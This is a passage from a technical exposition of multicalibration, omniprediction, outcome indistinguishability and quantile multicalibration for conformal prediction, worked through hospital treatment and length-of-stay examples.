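As with multicalibration, the guarantee is weaker for small groups. For a group with 2 percent of the population, $\alpha$ again grows by a factor of 100, so with $\alpha = 0.001$ and costs of 1 and 4, the permitted error is 0.8 per person. This guarantee is worthless, because treating everybody never costs more than 1 per person and costs only 0.72 in the population of 1,000. Keeping the error within the group at 0.008 requires $\alpha = 0.00001$.

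The guarantee also does not make losses equal across groups. If the record contains little useful information about one group, its members will have more false alarms and missed cases than others, even when the predictor does as well for them as any rule in $\mathcal{P}$.

### Boosting without assumptions about the data

Boosting combines many weak rules, each slightly better than guessing, into a strong one. Agnostic boosting does this without assuming that any rule fits the data well, and aims for an error rate close to that of the best rule in a given class. Gopalan and colleagues found that some boosting algorithms that long predate the definition of multicalibration produce multicalibrated predictors.

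Their own algorithm follows the same pattern. It divides the population into cells and predicts the outcome rate of each cell. If the weak learner finds a rule correlated with the outcome within a large cell, the algorithm uses the rule to split the cell in two. When there are too many cells, it merges those with similar outcome rates. It stops when the learner finds no more correlated rules in the large cells, and the predictor is then approximately multicalibrated. In 2002, Yishay Mansour and David McAllester had published a boosting algorithm based on splitting and merging. Researchers knew that such algorithms achieved low error rates, and the 2021 theorem extended the guarantee to a broad family of convex losses.

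For yes-or-no classifiers, the absolute loss is the error rate, and $k_\ell$ outputs yes when the predicted probability of yes is at least ½. The theorem therefore gives a classifier whose error rate is nearly as low as that of any classifier that linear combinations of $C$ can approximate closely. Kalai, Adam Klivans, Mansour and Rocco Servedio had already obtained this result using linear programming.

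The classifier can also do much better than the theorem guarantees. Suppose two traits divide a population into four equally common types:

| Trait 1 | Trait 2 | Outcome rate |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0.1 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.1 |
| No | Yes | 1 |

Let $C$ contain only the two traits. The rule "predict the outcome for people with trait 2" achieves the lowest average absolute loss of any linear combination, 0.25. But a perfectly multicalibrated predictor must give people with only trait 2 a prediction that nobody else gets. If they shared a prediction with any other type, at least one of the traits would be correlated with the outcome among the people who received it. The predictor therefore gives them a probability of 1 and everybody else at most 0.1, so its classifier is wrong for only 5 percent of the population. A threshold of a linear combination would do equally well here,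 but in the three-bit example a threshold does better than the multicalibrated predictor.

### When the benchmark is weak

An omnipredictor is only guaranteed to do about as well as the best rule in $C$ for each loss. In the parity example from Casacuberta and colleagues, if $C$ contains only the individual bits, the constant prediction of ½ meets this guarantee exactly for all convex losses of limited steepness. Yet a better predictor could reduce the error rate from 50 percent to zero. In the example with $x_1/(x_1+x_2)$, $C$ also contains only the individual measurements, but the omnipredictor is perfect. We therefore can't infer much about the quality of the predictions from the size of $C$ without some knowledge of the population.

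The guarantee can also be too loose to be useful if $C$ is so weak that the permitted error exceeds what its best rule saves. Suppose the best rule in $C$ would save a total of 5 for the 1,000 people in the cost example, compared with treating everybody. The guarantee allows an omnipredictor with an error of 0.008 per person to cost 8 more than that rule, which is 3 more than treating everybody.

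The guarantee is most valuable when $C$ contains the models people would otherwise use. A hospital that already has a risk score and a few treatment rules can include all of them in $C$. The new predictor will then do about as well as each of them for every convex loss of limited steepness, including losses nobody considered during training. To look for improvements, the hospital can train a more powerful model for one loss and compare it with the predictor on new data. If the more powerful model has a clearly lower loss, the hospital can add it to $C$ and continue training from the existing predictor.

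## What omniprediction does and does not require

Multicalibration guarantees omniprediction for convex losses, but it is a stronger condition than omniprediction requires. In their 2023 paper on loss minimisation and outcome indistinguishability, Gopalan and colleagues gave a shorter proof that uses only calibrated multiaccuracy, a weaker condition, and also covers nonconvex losses. Researchers later studied how much of calibrated multiaccuracy an omnipredictor needs.

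### A proof with simulated outcomes

Let $\tilde{y}$ again be a simulated outcome, equal to 1 with probability $p(x)$. For simulated outcomes the predictions are the true probabilities, so $k_\ell(p(x))$ is the best possible action for every person. The proof transfers this fact to real outcomes. For any loss $\ell$ and any benchmark rule $c$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(y, k_\ell(p(x)))] = \mathbb{E}[\ell(\tilde{y}, k_\ell(p(x)))] \leq \mathbb{E}[\ell(\tilde{y}, c(x))] = \mathbb{E}[\ell(y, c(x))].$$

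The inequality holds for every predictor, so only the equalities need an assumption. Gopalan and colleagues call the left equality decision OI, because it requires the actions chosen from the predictions to have the same average loss on real and simulated outcomes. The right equality is hypothesis OI, which requires the same of each benchmark rule. If these equalities hold with errors $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, the predictor is an omnipredictor with error $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$.

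To see what they require, let $\partial\ell(t) = \ell(1,t) - \ell(0,t)$ be the extra loss from an action $t$ when the person has the outcome. Then $\ell(y,t) = \ell(0,t) + y\,\partial\ell(t)$, so for any way of choosing actions $t(x)$, the real average loss exceeds the simulated one by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - p(x))\,\partial\ell(t(x))\big].$$

When the action is $k_\ell(p(x))$, the factor $\partial\ell(t(x))$ depends only on the prediction, so calibration makes the expression zero. When the action is $c(x)$, the expression is zero if the predictor is multiaccurate for the function $\partial\ell(c(x))$.

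The two hospitals with the same blood test show how forgiving this is. The predictor there satisfies calibrated multiaccuracy, although its predictions of 0.2 and 0.4 are wrong by 0.1 for every patient. Suppose needless treatment costs 1 and a missed case costs 3. The average costs are the same for real and simulated outcomes:

| Rule | Average cost per patient |
|---|---|
| Treat patients with a prediction of 0.4 | 0.6 |
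| Treat everybody | 0.7 |
| Treat the patients of one hospital only | 0.8 |
| Treat nobody | 0.9 |

The predictor does better than every rule that depends only on the hospital, and it provably does at least as well as these rules for any other costs.

### Losses that are not convex

The proof never uses convexity. The loss matters only because it determines the functions $\partial\ell(c(x))$ on which the predictor must be multiaccurate. The table gives sufficient conditions from Gopalan and colleagues, all of which also require calibration.

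| Losses | Benchmark rules | Multiaccuracy required on |
|---|---|---|
| Matching losses, including squared and logistic | Numerical | The rules themselves |
| All bounded losses | Yes-or-no | The rules themselves |
| All bounded losses of limited steepness | Numerical | Groups of people for whom $c(x)$ lies in a given short interval |
| All bounded losses | Numerical | Every bounded function of $c(x)$ |

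A matching loss has the form $g(t) - yt$, apart from terms that don't affect decisions, so $\partial\ell(t)$ is $-t$. For a yes-or-no rule, $\partial\ell(c(x))$ takes only two values, so it is a weighted sum of $c(x)$ and a constant. With the hospital's costs of 1 and 3, it equals $3 - 4c(x)$, where $c(x) = 1$ means treatment.

The method also explains why predicting ½ for everybody failed in the three-bit example when the loss depended only on whether the action was at least 0. For that loss and the rule $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 1.5$, $\partial\ell(c(x))$ is $-1$ for records with at least two ones and 1 for all others. The outcome rate in the first group is ¾, so predicting ½ isn't multiaccurate on it. Adding this group to $C$ forces the algorithm to correct the error.

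Gopalan and colleagues achieve calibrated multiaccuracy by alternating between removing a multiaccuracy error with a weak learner and recalibrating the predictions. Both steps reduce the squared distance from $p^*$. If the learner always finds a correlation of at least $\tau$, about $1/\tau^2$ calls to it are enough, the same order as for multiaccuracy alone. Their comparable bound for multicalibration with error $\alpha$ is about $1/(\alpha^2\tau^4)$ calls. For $\tau = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the bounds are 400 and 16 million calls, ignoring constants. Both are upper limits, so the real difference may be smaller.

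Standard software can do the multiaccuracy step by fitting a logistic regression with a penalty of $\alpha$ times the sum of the absolute weights. The derivative of the logistic loss with respect to the weight on $c$ is $\mathbb{E}[c(x)(p(x)-y)]$. At the best fit, the penalty offsets this derivative, which it can do only if the derivative is at most $\alpha$ in absolute value, so the fitted model is multiaccurate with error $\alpha$.

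### When the benchmark can change with the prediction

Calibrated multiaccuracy guarantees that a doctor who acts on the predictions does at least as well as one who follows any fixed rule in the comparison class. A doctor who combines the predictions with such a rule may do better still. At the hospitals, 20 percent of the patients with a prediction of 0.2 have the outcome, so leaving them all untreated gives an average loss of 0.6 per patient. Treating the western half of them, whose true risk is 0.3, would reduce this to 0.5. No hospital rule beats the predictor over the whole population, but a doctor can beat the predictor by switching to a hospital rule whenever the prediction is 0.2.

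Gopalan, Kim and Reingold (2023), in *Swap Agnostic Learning, or Characterizing Omniprediction via Multicalibration*, define a stronger guarantee that excludes such improvements. After seeing the predictor, an adversary chooses a loss $\ell_v$ and a rule $c_v$ for each predicted value $v$. The predictor is a swap omnipredictor with error $\varepsilon$ if, for every choice of losses,

$$\mathbb{E}_v\Big[\mathbb{E}[\ell_v(y, k_{\ell_v}(v)) \mid p(x)=v]\Big] \leq \mathbb{E}_v\Big[\min_{c_v \in C}\mathbb{E}[\ell_v(y, c_v(x)) \mid p(x)=v]\Big] + \varepsilon.$$

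The name comes from online learning, where swap regret measures how much a player would have gained by consistently replacing each of its choices with another.

For convex losses that meet some mild conditions, swap omniprediction is equivalent to swap multicalibration, the version in which the worst group can differ at each predicted value. Swap multicalibration implies swap omniprediction by the convexity proof for ordinary omniprediction. That proof applies to each predicted value separately, so it still holds when the rule and the loss vary with the prediction.

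The other direction needs only the squared loss. Suppose that among people with the prediction $v$, some function $c$ with values between −1 and 1 has a correlation $\rho = \mathbb{E}[c(x)(y-v) \mid p(x)=v]$ with the errors. Replacing $v$ with $v + \rho\,c(x)$ lowers their average squared loss by at least

$$2\rho^2 - \rho^2 = \rho^2.$$

If the benchmark includes these adjusted predictions and the adversary can gain at most $\varepsilon$ overall, then the average of $\rho^2$ is at most $\varepsilon$, so the average of $|\rho|$ is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. In the hospital example, let $c$ be 1 in the west and −1 in the east. Among patients who receive 0.2, $\rho$ is 0.1, and the adjusted predictions, 0.3 in the west and 0.1 in the east, are exactly right.

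If an adversary can gain almost nothing over a predictor on the squared loss, it can therefore gain little on any of these convex losses. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved a simpler version in 1998, showing that a predictor is calibrated exactly when replacing any of its predictions with another constant cannot lower the squared loss. Multicalibration extends this from constants to the functions in $C$.

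Swap multicalibration differs little from ordinary multicalibration in practice. Gopalan and colleagues note that the known multicalibration algorithms check each predicted value separately, so they already achieve the swap version. Rounding the outputs of any other multicalibrated predictor also achieves it, as with strict multicalibration.

### An omnipredictor with the wrong average

This equivalence left open whether ordinary omniprediction requires some weaker form of accuracy. In October 2026, Casacuberta and colleagues proved in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* that ordinary omniprediction doesn't even require the average prediction to match the overall outcome rate.

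Moving a prediction toward a person's true probability, without passing it, never increases the expected loss. Suppose the true probability is $p^*$, and we raise a prediction from $q$ to $r$, where $q < r \leq p^*$. Let $a$ be the best action at probability $q$ and $b$ the best at $r$. The expected loss of each action is a linear function of the probability, so the expected loss of $b$ minus that of $a$ is linear too. This difference is at least zero at $q$ and at most zero at $r$, so it can't rise above zero beyond $r$, and $b$ is at least as good as $a$ at $p^*$. The same reasoning works for lowering a prediction that is too high.

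If we move any of an omnipredictor's predictions toward the truth, the result is still an omnipredictor. We can choose which people's predictions to correct, and if we correct only the overestimates or only the underestimates, the two no longer balance.

In the parity example, where $C$ contains only the individual bits, predicting ½ for everybody is an omnipredictor with no error for convex losses of limited steepness. Raising the prediction to 1 for everyone who has the outcome, and leaving it at ½ for everyone else, gives another omnipredictor with no error, because every change is toward the truth. Its average prediction is 0.75, while the outcome rate is 0.5. It is also badly calibrated, since nobody who receives a prediction of ½ has the outcome.

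The same step can create a false difference between groups. Suppose each record also names one of two clinics, which has no connection with the outcome, and $C$ contains both clinics. Predicting ½ for everybody is still multicalibrated. This time, correct only the underestimates in the north and only the overestimates in the south:

| Clinic | Prediction for people with the outcome | Prediction for people without it | Average prediction | Outcome rate |
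|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1 | ½ | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| South | ½ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The average over both clinics is now correct, and the predictor still does at least as well as every rule in $C$, but it makes northern patients appear three times as likely to have the outcome as southern patients. If treatment is worthwhile at a risk of 0.6, doctors will treat every northern patient who needs it and no southern patients.

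Parity is only the simplest case. Casacuberta and colleagues need a yes-or-no function $f$ that is nearly uncorrelated with everything in $C$:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[c(x)(f(x) - ½)]\big| \leq \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } c \text{ in } C.$$

If the outcome is $f(x)$, predicting ½ for everyone gives an omnipredictor with error proportional to $\varepsilon$. Each prediction is off by ½, so either the overestimates or the underestimates contribute at least ¼ to the average error. Correcting only the other group leaves an omnipredictor whose average prediction differs from the average outcome by at least ¼. A counting argument shows that such an $f$ exists when the population is varied enough and the functions in $C$ have short descriptions. To find one that can also be computed efficiently, Casacuberta and colleagues rely on unproven assumptions similar to those used to build pseudorandom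 generators.

A good omnipredictor therefore need not be accurate for any group, so a company can't cite good decisions on average as evidence that its predictor is accurate for groups. However, the bad predictors in these examples are built using $f$, which no rule in $C$ can approximate. The theorem shows that the definition of omniprediction permits such predictors, not that training usually produces them. Omnipredictors trained through multicalibration or calibrated multiaccuracy have accurate averages for the groups in $C$, but those trained only to achieve low losses are not guaranteed to.

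### Why loss OI needs more accuracy

Loss OI is stricter. Its tests measure how much more a benchmark rule loses than the predictor,

$$\ell(y, c(x)) - \ell(y, k_\ell(p(x))),$$

and require the average to be about the same for real and simulated outcomes. Omniprediction requires only that the real average not be much below zero. The extra requirement has a practical use. A hospital can calculate the simulated average from records and predictions alone, so it can estimate how much better the predictor will do than an existing rule without waiting five years for the outcomes.

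The parity predictor with an average of 0.75 fails this test. Under the squared loss, its average loss is 0.125 on both real and simulated outcomes. Always predicting 0 has an average loss of 0.5 on real outcomes and 0.75 on simulated ones. The predictor's advantage over always predicting 0 is therefore 0.625 on simulated outcomes but only 0.375 on real ones.

Decision OI and hypothesis OI together imply loss OI. Casacuberta and colleagues prove the converse when the benchmark includes every constant action and the loss has a neutral action, one whose loss doesn't depend on the outcome. For the squared loss, predicting ½ is neutral. A neutral action has the same loss on real and simulated outcomes. So if the difference measured by loss OI is at most $\alpha$ when the predictor is compared with this action, the loss of the predictor's own actions differs by at most $\alpha$ between real and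 simulated outcomes, which is decision OI. Comparing the predictor with any other rule $c$ then shows that the rule's loss differs by at most $2\alpha$, which is hypothesis OI.

Many losses that lack a neutral action can gain one if we change how we count losses. For example, a hospital that assigns a loss of 3 to each missed case can instead assign a gain of 3 to each patient it correctly treats. The difference in loss between treating and not treating stays the same, and not treating becomes neutral.

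Loss OI is thus equivalent to a form of calibrated multiaccuracy in which the losses determine both parts. The multiaccuracy part covers the functions $\partial\ell(c(x))$. The calibration part covers only the errors weighted by $\partial\ell(k_\ell(p(x)))$, which for the squared loss is $1 - 2p(x)$. For a small family of losses, the calibration part may therefore require much less than a low ECE.

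Even full multicalibration on $C$ doesn't guarantee loss OI for every convex loss. The three-bit population gives a counterexample when the predictor assigns ½ to everybody, the loss is $(y-t)^4$, and a benchmark rule outputs the number of ones minus 1. Here $\partial\ell(t) = 1 - 4t + 6t^2 - 4t^3$, and the cube of the rule's output is correlated with the outcome even though the output itself is not. The rule's average loss is therefore 4 on real outcomes but 2.5 on simulated ones. This gap doesn't matter for omniprediction here, because the predictor's loss is only 1/16.

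The constant prediction here is a swap omnipredictor for convex losses of limited steepness, and this loss meets that limit over the rule's range of outputs. However, the prediction does not satisfy loss OI. The hospital predictor satisfies loss OI for rules that depend only on the hospital, but it is not a swap omnipredictor. Neither condition therefore implies the other, as Gopalan and colleagues had already shown using the squared and fourth-power losses. Their strongest condition, swap loss OI, implies both and is equivalent to swap multicalibration on the functions $\partial\ell(c(x))$ for suitable families of losses.

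### How much data omniprediction takes

An omnipredictor $p$ that had to match every possible rule would have to learn $p^*$. Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, prove that the largest excess loss of $p$, over decision problems with losses between 0 and 1, is at most twice the average distance between $p$ and $p^*$ and at least 1/210 of the square of that distance. If each record has ten numbers and we know only that $p^*$ varies smoothly with them, the distance may shrink no faster than $n^{-1/12}$ with $n$ samples. Reducing it to 0.1 could then take on the order of $10^{12}$ samples.

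Restricting the benchmark makes the task feasible. Noarov and Roth report that Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim showed in 2025 that about $d/\varepsilon^2$ samples are enough for a broad family of losses, where $d$ measures the complexity of the functions that the losses and benchmark rules generate. Matching the best yes-or-no classifier in a class under a single loss already takes about this many samples, with $d$ the class's VC dimension. Training for all the losses therefore needs no more data than training for one, apart from logarithmic factors.

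This is less than multicalibration needs when we measure the error by ECE. The following table shows how the requirements depend on $\varepsilon$, ignoring constants, logarithmic factors and the complexity of $C$:

| Goal | Samples for error $\varepsilon$ | For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Omniprediction | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 10,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy | Between $\varepsilon^{-2.5}$ and $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | 100,000 to 1 million |
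| Multicalibration | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | 1 million |

The range for calibrated multiaccuracy comes from Gibbs and Tibshirani. Their lower bound applies even when each record is one number and multiaccuracy must hold only for that number. A low ECE requires a predictor to use few values, so that many people share each one, but multiaccuracy requires enough values to follow the relationship between the record and the outcome. Their algorithm for the upper bound checks every function in $C$, so it is impractical for large classes.

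Most decisions don't require a low ECE. A doctor with a treatment threshold needs to know whether the predictions above and below it are right on average, and errors at neighbouring predictions can cancel. Noarov and Roth describe how omniprediction reduces to this kind of threshold calibration together with multiaccuracy on the functions $\partial\ell(c(x))$. Suppose 10,000 people are spread evenly over 100 predicted values, with outcome rates near ½. The observed rate at each value will typically be off by 0.04 by chance, and ECE averages the absolute values of these errors. If we add up the signed errors for everyone above any given threshold and divide by 10,000, the typical error is less than 0.005.

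Casacuberta and colleagues caution against concluding that omniprediction is easier to achieve than every multigroup condition. The gap that Gibbs and Tibshirani found depends on measuring calibration by ECE. Under a weaker measure that captures only the calibration needed for decisions, calibrated multiaccuracy has the same optimal rate as loss OI.

### Combining the best rule for each threshold

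The algorithm of Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim produces a randomized predictor, and they asked whether a deterministic one could do as well. Gibbs and Tibshirani found a deterministic predictor that does so for proper losses, which are losses where reporting the true probability minimizes the expected loss. Any decision problem defines a proper loss when the user treats the prediction as the true probability and chooses the best action.

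Their method uses a theorem that writes every bounded proper loss, apart from some technical exceptions, as a weighted average of simple threshold losses:

$$\ell_\theta(p,y) = \begin{cases}\theta & \text{if } p > \theta \text{ and } y = 0,\\ 1-\theta & \text{if } p \leq \theta \text{ and } y = 1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A predictor that does well at every threshold $\theta$ therefore does well for all these losses. The method finds the best rule in the benchmark class for each threshold on a fine grid, then combines these rules into one predictor.

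The rules can contradict each other. For example, the rule for a threshold of 0.2 may put a patient's risk below 0.2, while the rule for 0.6 puts it above 0.6. If this happens for 200 patients in the sample and 60 of them have the outcome, the combined predictor gives them a risk of 0.3, which disagrees with both rules. When two rules are consistent, the predictor can give a value that agrees with both.

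In June 2026 Noarov and Roth extended the result beyond proper losses, using the method that made their multicalibrated predictor deterministic. About $\log|\mathcal{A}|/\varepsilon^2$ samples are enough for a deterministic predictor to pass every test in any finite class $\mathcal{A}$ of sample-access tests. Choosing the tests that guarantee omniprediction gives a deterministic omnipredictor at the optimal rate. In an earlier deterministic method, the number of samples needed grew as $\varepsilon^{-10}$.

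Noarov and Roth also obtain, with an optimal number of samples, deterministic panpredictors, which satisfy the omniprediction guarantee within each group in a collection. Even this guarantee doesn't require accurate averages within groups. In the example where the predictions average 0.75 in the north and 0.25 in the south, every correction brought a patient's prediction closer to the truth, so the predictor satisfies the guarantee within each clinic too.

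### A single linear score

If omniprediction requires so little accuracy, the predictor may be simple. A single-index model computes one weighted sum of a person's measurements and converts it to a probability with a non-decreasing function. In 2025 Hu, Tian and Yang built omnipredictors for matching losses from about $1/\varepsilon^2$ such models, or 10,000 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and asked whether one could be enough. The November 2026 theorem by Bateni and colleagues about a single linear score shows that one model is enough.

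A short calculation shows why calibrated multiaccuracy isn't necessary here. For a matching loss $g(t) - yt$, the action $k_\ell(p)$ minimises $g(t) - pt$, so $g(k_\ell(p)) - g(c) \leq p\,(k_\ell(p) - c)$ for any other action $c$. Subtracting $y\,(k_\ell(p) - c)$ from both sides and averaging gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(y,k_\ell(p(x)))] - \mathbb{E}[\ell(y,c(x))] \leq \mathbb{E}[(p(x)-y)\,k_\ell(p(x))] - \mathbb{E}[(p(x)-y)\,c(x)].$$

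Calibration makes the first term on the right zero, and multiaccuracy makes the second term zero. But omniprediction requires only that the first term be no larger than the second, for every loss and every benchmark rule.

Bateni and colleagues achieve this by fitting the curve with least squares for each possible set of weights. They use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that at least one set of weights satisfies the inequality. For bounded measurements and sufficiently smooth losses, about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples are enough to learn a suitable model, regardless of how many measurements each record contains. However, the learner may have to search through a huge number of possible weights.

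The 2026 theorem shows that omniprediction doesn't require calibrated multiaccuracy, at least when the weights are bounded and the losses meet the theorem's regularity conditions. The result seems to contradict the 2023 paper by Gopalan and colleagues, who state that single-index models can't always achieve calibrated multiaccuracy and conclude that such models can't always be omnipredictors for matching losses either. That conclusion would follow only if omniprediction required calibrated multiaccuracy.

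With more than two possible outcomes, the predictor must give a probability for each. For $K$ outcomes and $d$ measurements, Bateni and colleagues prove that $\min(d, K-1)$ linear scores are always enough for their family of matching losses, and that some populations require that many. A hospital choosing among four diagnoses from 20 measurements would need at most three scores. Each diagnosis's probability may have to depend on all the scores, because in some populations restricting even one diagnosis to a single score increases the loss.

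More outcomes may also require more data. For three outcomes, the sample size still grows as $\varepsilon^{-2}$, apart from logarithmic factors. For four or more, the general bound is $\varepsilon^{-(K-1)}$, where $K$ is the number of outcomes. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, ignoring constants, that is about a million samples for four outcomes and 100 million for five. Bateni and colleagues reduce the bound to $\varepsilon^{-2}$ for any fixed number of outcomes when the possible records satisfy a geometric condition, but it is not known whether this rate is possible in general. An earlier algorithm by Hu and co-authors needs about $\varepsilon^{-(K+1)}$ samples but covers a broader family of losses.

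## Multicalibration for quantiles

A probability is enough to describe a yes-or-no outcome, but a hospital stay can last any number of days, and its mean leaves out much of what a hospital needs to know. Suppose everybody on one ward stays for 5 days, while on a second ward 90 percent of patients stay for 2 days and 10 percent for 32. The mean is 5 days on both wards, so a predictor that outputs 5 for everybody is multicalibrated for means on the two wards. If the hospital reserves each bed for 5 days, the reservation will match every stay on the first ward, but one patient in ten on the second will still be there 27 days after it ends.

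### Thresholds and pinball loss

To plan for long stays, the hospital needs a number that most stays won't exceed. The quantile at level $\tau$ is the value $v$ for which $\Pr[y \leq v] = \tau$. The quantile at level ½ is the median, and at level 0.9, nine stays in ten last $v$ days or less. A quantile predictor $f$ gives each individual a threshold $f(x)$ for a chosen level. Its coverage is the share of outcomes that fall at or below their thresholds.

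Quantile multicalibration requires the right coverage in every group at every threshold. For each $S$ in $C$ and each threshold $v$ that $f$ gives to members of $S$,

$$\Pr[\,y \leq v \mid f(x) = v,\ x \in S\,] = \tau.$$

The condition for means compares the average outcome with $v$, so a few very long stays can change whether it holds. Coverage depends only on how many outcomes exceed the threshold. If the 32-day stays became 100-day stays, the mean would rise, but a threshold of 10 days would still cover 90 percent of the stays in the second ward.

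A coverage error doesn't show how far the threshold is from the right value. If patients stay 2 days longer than predicted on average, adding 2 days corrects the mean. But if a threshold covers 82 percent of stays instead of the intended 90, the correction could be an hour or a month, depending on how long the stays above the threshold last.

The condition has to hold at each threshold because a predictor can easily get the right coverage in every group with meaningless thresholds. For example, it could give a random 90 percent of people a threshold longer than any possible stay and everyone else a threshold shorter than any possible stay. Its coverage would be 90 percent in every group, but 100 percent among people with the high threshold and zero among the rest.

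For means, the squared loss measures progress toward the truth. For quantiles, the pinball loss does the same job:

$$L_\tau(v, y) = \begin{cases}\tau\,(y - v) & \text{if } y > v,\\ (1-\tau)\,(v - y) & \text{if } y \leq v.\end{cases}$$

At level 0.9, each day by which a stay exceeds the threshold costs 0.9, and each day by which it falls short costs 0.1. Raising $v$ slightly therefore costs $1-\tau$ per unit for every outcome the threshold already covers, and saves $\tau$ per unit for every outcome above it. The slope of the expected loss is

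$$(1-\tau)\Pr[y \leq v] - \tau\Pr[y > v] = \Pr[y \leq v] - \tau,$$

which is exactly the coverage error. The loss is lowest where the error is zero, at the quantile.

### Moving one threshold at a time

Jung, Noarov and colleagues (2022), in *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, used this fact to adapt the patching algorithm for means. Their algorithm, BatchMVP, scales outcomes to lie between 0 and 1 and takes its thresholds from an evenly spaced grid. It allows each group a small average error:

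$$\sum_v \Pr[f(x)=v \mid x \in S]\,\big(\Pr[\,y \leq v \mid f(x)=v,\ x\in S\,] - \tau\big)^2 \leq \frac{\alpha}{\Pr[x \in S]}.$$

Coverage in a slice that makes up a share $m$ of the population is then off by at most $\sqrt{\alpha/m}$. For $\alpha = 0.0001$, that is 5 percentage points for a slice of 4 percent and 10 points for a slice of 1 percent.

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Start with any thresholds, rounded to the grid.
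2. If every group meets the condition, stop. Otherwise find the group and threshold for which the share of the population times the squared coverage error is largest.
3. Move everybody in that slice to the grid value that brings their coverage closest to $\tau$.
4. Go back to step 2.

For example, suppose the target is 90 percent and 1,000 diabetic patients have a threshold of 8 days. Only 820 of them stay for 8 days or less, so the coverage is 82 percent. Another 80 leave at an even rate between day 8 and day 10, and the last 100 stay longer. The algorithm raises the threshold to 10 days, which covers 900 patients. The pinball loss changes as follows:

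| Length of stay | Patients | Change in loss per patient | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 8 days | 820 | +0.2 | +164 |
| 8 to 10 days | 80 | −0.8 on average | −64 |
| More than 10 days | 100 | −1.8 | −180 |

The total loss falls by 80, or 0.08 per patient. We can also calculate this from the slope of the loss. As the threshold rises from 8 to 10 days, the coverage error shrinks steadily from 8 percentage points to zero, so the loss per patient falls by the area of a triangle with base 2 and height 0.08, which is 0.08. As with means, the patch may disturb calibration on other slices, but it lowers the average loss over the whole population.

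### Why the outcomes must be spread out

To prove that the algorithm stops, we need every patch to reduce the loss by some minimum amount. Jung and colleagues assume that coverage can't rise too suddenly: raising a threshold by $\Delta$ raises the coverage by at most $\rho\Delta$. Correcting an error of size $a$ then requires moving the threshold by at least $a/\rho$, and the loss falls by at least the area of a triangle with that base and height $a$:

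$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{a}{\rho}\cdot a = \frac{a^2}{2\rho}.$$

For instance, if each day added to the prediction raised coverage among the diabetic patients by at most 20 percentage points, any correction that raised their coverage from 82 to 90 percent would lower their average loss by at least 0.016.

Without this assumption, coverage might jump from 82 to 97 percent at a single value, in which case no threshold covers exactly 90 percent. And if the jump is just above the current threshold, the triangle has almost no base, so even a large coverage error doesn't guarantee much progress. Coverage has jumps of this kind when hospitals record stays in whole days. A standard remedy is to add a small random number to each outcome. For example, adding a random fraction of a day to each stay ensures that coverage rises by no more than 100 percentage points per day, but it also blurs the thresholds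 by up to a day.

The mean version doesn't need this assumption because the correction is the same size as the error in the mean. Smoothness also matters when choosing the grid. If the grid is too coarse, rounding a corrected threshold can undo the progress, but a finer grid can split a group's error among more slices. Balancing these two effects limits the number of patches to order $\rho^3/\alpha^2$, regardless of the number of groups.

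Coverage on a sample rises in jumps, even when the population's outcomes are smooth, because a sample contains finitely many values. Jung and colleagues therefore show that each patch makes progress in the population, and that the sample is close enough to the population for the patch to make progress on the sample too. They don't need to collect new data for each patch or add noise for privacy, because a patch consists of only a group, an old threshold and a shift. A given number of patches can therefore produce only a limited number of predictors, and a large enough sample gives accurate estimates for all of them at once.

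This proof gives a very conservative bound on the number of cases needed. For $\rho = 1$, $\alpha = 0.01$ and 20 groups, the worst-case theorem requires about $10^{19}$. A second theorem uses the number of patches the algorithm actually made, which is usually far below the limit.

Jung and colleagues also give a simpler method, BatchGCP, which guarantees coverage within groups but not at each threshold, and so is the quantile counterpart of multiaccuracy. It starts with any thresholds $f_0(x)$ and adds an adjustment $\lambda_S$ for each group $S$ a person belongs to. It chooses all the adjustments together by solving a single optimisation problem, minimising the pinball loss. At the minimum, coverage is correct in every group, because if it were wrong in some group, changing that group's adjustment would lower the loss further.

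### Conformal prediction

The main use of these algorithms so far is to attach reliable error margins to other models' predictions. Suppose a model $h$ predicts how long each patient will stay, and a hospital wants an interval around the prediction that contains the true stay 90 percent of the time. Split conformal prediction, a simple and popular method, takes a sample of, say, 999 patients whose records the model was not trained on. It scores each one by $s = |y - h(x)|$, the distance between the true stay and the prediction. If the 900th smallest score is 4 days, every new patient gets an interval from 4 days below the prediction to 4 days above it.

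If a new patient belongs to the same population as the other 999, her score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 among all the scores. Her stay is inside the interval when her rank is 900 or lower, which has probability 0.9. This guarantee holds even if the model is bad, although a bad model has large scores and hence wide intervals. The method also works for outcomes that aren't numbers. For a diagnosis, the score of each candidate can be 1 minus the probability the model assigns to it, and the method outputs all candidates with low scores.

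However, the 90 percent is an average over all patients. Suppose nine tenths of the hospital's patients are surgical and the rest psychiatric. If the intervals contain the true stay for 94 percent of surgical patients and 54 percent of psychiatric patients, the overall coverage is still 90 percent. Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Online Multivalid Learning*, point out that intervals with 95 percent coverage could be wrong for every member of a group smaller than 5 percent of the population. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Moment Multicalibration for Uncertainty Estimation*, give the example of a patient with high blood pressure who hears that a drug will bring her diastolic pressure to between 70 and 80, with 95 percent coverage. If that coverage is an average over all patients, the drug may still tend to raise blood pressure in people with her ancestry and family history.

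Hospitals could find a separate threshold for each group, but a patient who belongs to several groups would then have several intervals. Rina Foygel Barber and co-authors proposed using the widest one, which makes many intervals wider than necessary.

Quantile multicalibration gives each patient one interval that is valid for all her groups. We treat the score $s$ as the outcome and learn a threshold $f(x)$ for it, so the interval becomes $h(x) \pm f(x)$. Multivalid coverage means that

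$$\Pr\big[\,|y - h(x)| \leq v \;\big|\; f(x)=v,\ x \in S\,\big] = \tau$$

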